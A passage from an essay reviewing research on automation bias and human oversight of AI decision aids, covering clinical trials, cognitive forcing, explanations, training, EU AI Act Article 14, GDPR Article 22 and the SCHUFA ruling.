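| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of answers that repeated its mistake from 64% to 48%. People still did much better on these meals if they never saw the AI. Forcing barely changed the overall score because people also relied less on the AI when it was right, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

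Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which matters to an employer whose staff can find ways around a screen they dislike. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of this group who got the whole task right from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

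Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among participants who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

People who decide first can still use good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, then made each one again after seeing an AI's answer. They corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the right diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so over-reliance can explain at most 13. The counts do not measure how much better or worse the clinicians would have done if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

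### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI that has worked well for months can malfunction, for instance because of faulty inputs or a change in the patients it is used on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors.

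1. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.
2. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and half of each block was abnormal.
3. A random half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise.
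4. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.
5. Every recording came with pictures of the sound. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

In the first block, 81% of the participants' final answers were right, below the 90% they would have scored by copying the AI. In the last block, 58% were right. From the second block on, the participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's, but less accurate than the answers that people who decided first gave before seeing the AI's.

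Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Over all four blocks the two groups did about equally well, so this is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it does harm. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer in the last block matched the AI's. People who decided first therefore ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time, though some of those errors will have been their own.

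Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly about changes in the system. Trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. The group that decided first became less confident even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate.

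To see how this could happen, suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent.

- They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 22.4% of cases.
- The AI is the one that is right in 19.2 ÷ 22.4 = 86% of those disagreements.

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer to the AI when they disagree. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in 80% of cases. Eight disagreements in ten recordings would be strong evidence that the 96% figure no longer holds, but a doctor will only notice this by keeping count. A doctor who considers each disagreement separately will keep concluding that the AI is probably right, and will lose confidence in their own judgment while continuing to trust the AI.

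The experiment has some weaknesses. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. The accuracy of people's first answers stayed fairly steady, which counts against tiredness, but only 24 people gave them. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the AI's total failure, and they may have confused people as well as warned them. More than a third of the participants were still students, although the researchers found that experience did not change the results. Participants also had no patient to examine. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases; a real decline might be slower and harder to notice, or might come and go.

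### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, every suggestion came with an explanation, but when the advice was wrong and appeared immediately, only 8% of participants picked the right ingredient. The researchers think people rarely study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

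*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. If an AI ranks an applicant last because "the required licence is missing", the recruiter can look for the licence in seconds. If the reason is that the applicant's career resembles those of people who left early, checking it takes as long as assessing the applicant from scratch, and most recruiters will not bother. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people that fit this account, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which showing people part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than showing the complete solution did.

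Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make users more accepting of a system but often do not improve decisions. Explanations that are very technical, demanding or oversimplified can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review misses part of the evidence because it excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations. However, a broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team is consistent with its conclusion. Vicente and Matute note that the meta-analysis found no significant difference in joint performance between experiments with and without explanations.

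Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves. This depends on people having a reason to make the effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a bonus and feedback doubled how often people caught wrong answers.

### Training and warnings

A short lesson about ChatGPT can reduce people's trust in it without improving their judgement. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

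| | Introduction only | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Since half of the answers were wrong, students who read the longer text handled 57% of all answers appropriately, compared with 62.5% for the others. Taking more time did not clearly help students either. Those who spent longer on wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right answers tended to reject more. The sample is very small, so the longer text may still have a modest benefit.

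Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging and improving their exchanges with a chatbot. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested question to put to it. Some of these questions left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for other pupils, and were about as willing as the others to use the good ones. When they used a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final scores were modestly higher.

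However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the 116 pupils were not a random sample of workshop and non-workshop pupils. Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether the habits lasted.

Longer training does not make experts immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

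Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. As in the mammogram experiment, part of that loss occurred because the doctors did not get correct advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show whether the course helped. A similar group without the course might have lost more.

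Warnings are easier to provide than courses. In the first of their recent experiments, Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify tissue samples for a fictitious disease with help from a biased AI. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. The students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias than those told the success rate. This suggests that Schlicker's doctors might have been more alert if they had been told that the AI was wrong in 4% of cases. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also worked.

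Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, got a different result. They had people classify images with advice that became worse during the experiment, as in the heart-sound trial, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to a summary by TRR 318, their research centre, calling for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. A warning can make people re-examine the evidence, but it cannot help them interpret it. Vicente and Matute's participants could rely on their own judgment because the images were easy to judge. People who cannot judge a case well may only replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

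### Answer formats and counter-evidence

The form of the advice also matters. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola summarises experiments comparing systems that give direct answers with systems that support people's own deliberation. People relied more on the direct answers over time, and when the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A manager who measured only the first weeks would see faster work and might miss the later difficulty in detecting errors.

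*Just Following AI Orders* compared recommendations with descriptive flags, which point out something about a case without recommending a response. Clinicians and non-experts read about mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm recommended a response, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of algorithm only flagged cases, their decisions stayed unbiased. This is a good result because the people were less biased than the algorithm. If the algorithm had been the better judge, flags that left their decisions unchanged would not have helped.

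A confidence display shows reviewers which recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a display with 72 AI-trained doctors. The doctors evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

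The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the display was partly a second opinion. The trial cannot separate the display's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. The method is also unusually well suited to catching planted errors, because the other models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. If ChatGPT and the other three models all made the same mistake on a real case, the doctor would see a wrong diagnosis with a green light.

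Other designs supply reasons against the recommendation. Jovchevski's team proposes a "reflection machine", which prompts reviewers to reconsider their reasons for a decision, and a "defeater", which gives them evidence that undermines the recommendation. The loan officer assessing an applicant with an irregular income could see, next to the high-risk label, a note that the AI's training data contained few such people. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even cognitive forcing focuses on the machine's recommendation, because the explanations concern only what the machine decided. It proposes support that starts from the hypotheses the person is considering.

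These are proposals, and reviewers could learn to click past a counter-argument as easily as any other message. If the software shows one with every recommendation, most will be objections to correct answers, and the reviewer may start rejecting good advice or stop reading. Counter-arguments should be most useful when shown only in cases where the AI is known to be weak, such as those involving irregular incomes.

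### Monitoring by the organisation

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than doctors to detect a failing system, because they can follow its performance across many patients. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A doctor who uses it ten times can expect 1.5 errors instead of 1, a difference nobody would notice. A hospital that checks 1,000 of the tool's answers can expect 150 errors instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 20.

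However, the hospital needs something to check the answers against. It would be easier to watch for changes in how often the AI reports a problem, but this would have missed the failure in the heart-sound experiment. Judging from the researchers' counts of planted errors, the AI called 6, 7, 6 and then 5 out of ten recordings abnormal in the four blocks. Five recordings in the last block were in fact abnormal, but the AI got all ten wrong.

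A hospital could detect what that method misses by having every doctor record a judgement before seeing the AI's and tracking how often the two disagree. In the earlier calculation, the disagreement rate would have risen from 22% to 80%. Cognitive forcing could therefore help the organisation even if it does not improve individual doctors' decisions. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help to preserve doctors' skills, though it takes time. Nobody has yet tested either benefit in this setting.

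Spatola wants public agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly, and to monitor over-reliance once the system is running. Such monitoring reveals patterns of error and prompts someone to repair or withdraw the system. It does little for a patient who has already been misdiagnosed, so it does not replace checking individual cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

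The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements, including human oversight, to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would fall into this group. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

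Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, not even algorithm aversion, although a reviewer who rejects good advice can also harm the people whose cases they decide. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments and warned that keeping a human in the loop would not work in every case, but the final text of the Act omits this explanation.

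Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the duty and the causes of automation bias. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but it appears in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, the hospital, not the software company, decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent reviewers, but the specific duty about automation bias falls only on providers. That duty would also be hard to enforce, because a court would often need to know what the unbiased decision would have been to prove that a reviewer over-relied on an AI. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

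The trials give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. A provider could try to meet the duty with a page in the manual, like the text Puppart and Aru's students read. Vicente and Matute's warnings did help, but their participants still made more errors with the AI than people working without it. The duty to let reviewers notice malfunctions is even harder to meet, since 42 of Schlicker's 48 participants did not mention a malfunction unprompted when the AI's accuracy had fallen to zero. The Act also requires providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use, so it does not depend entirely on reviewers.

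Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. When the duties apply to a particular provider therefore depends on the type of system and the outcome of that proposal.

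### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

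The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidance. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not count a token gesture. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the distinction between automated and human decisions too simple because automation bias can distort a formally human decision.

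In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company, since the lender often cannot explain the score and the scoring company would not have to explain the decision.

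The ruling makes the reviewer's actual behaviour legally important but gives no method for measuring it. The rate at which a bank follows the score is as ambiguous as any other acceptance rate. A better test would be to give some staff the file without the score and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw the score.

### Legitimacy, appeals and responsibility

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticises such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because a government can use the promise of human review to justify a flawed algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, and can blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. Green would require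 an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and would then let the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. According to Spatola, US states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public-sector AI that include human review and impact assessments.

Experimental evidence supports Green's concern about legitimacy. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to judge the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer did very little checking. It closed fully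 among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a seriously flawed process look legitimate.

The experiments measured opinions about described cases and did not test whether governments exploit those opinions. Participants may also have ignored how closely the reviewer checked because they wanted someone with the authority to say no, which the reviewer had whether or not the check was thorough. But that authority doesn't help a defendant with a wrong risk score if the reviewer never uses it.

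Patients seem to care more about how the review works. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read about medical consultations and trusted doctors less when the doctors used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor formed an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output. Participants expected this order to protect against over-reliance, which is reasonable, but the same order failed to protect Schlicker's doctors. A clinic could therefore gain patients' trust by having its doctors decide first, without making their diagnoses more accurate.

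The best defence of human review is that someone who appeals against a decision can bring evidence the system never had, such as payslips showing that they had no income in the months for which Robodebt assigned them one. The official who hears the appeal knows that something may be wrong and where to look, whereas participants in the trials had to find the errors unprompted. Their poor performance is therefore weak evidence against appeals, but stronger evidence against relying on routine approval before a decision takes effect.

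Appeals help only people who know about the decision, can get the evidence and have the time to pursue it. Britain's subpostmasters could dispute a shortfall by telephone, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the records that would have proved them right. An organisation that promises a right to contest its decisions therefore has to disclose enough information for people to use that right.

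Human review also keeps a person accountable for the decision, which a fully automated process may not. Critics who want to remove the reviewer on grounds of accuracy still have to say who would be accountable instead. But keeping a reviewer only for this purpose creates a moral crumple zone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with the doctor. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for ignoring a patient's symptoms, but not solely responsible for a fault that only the hospital's pooled records would have revealed.
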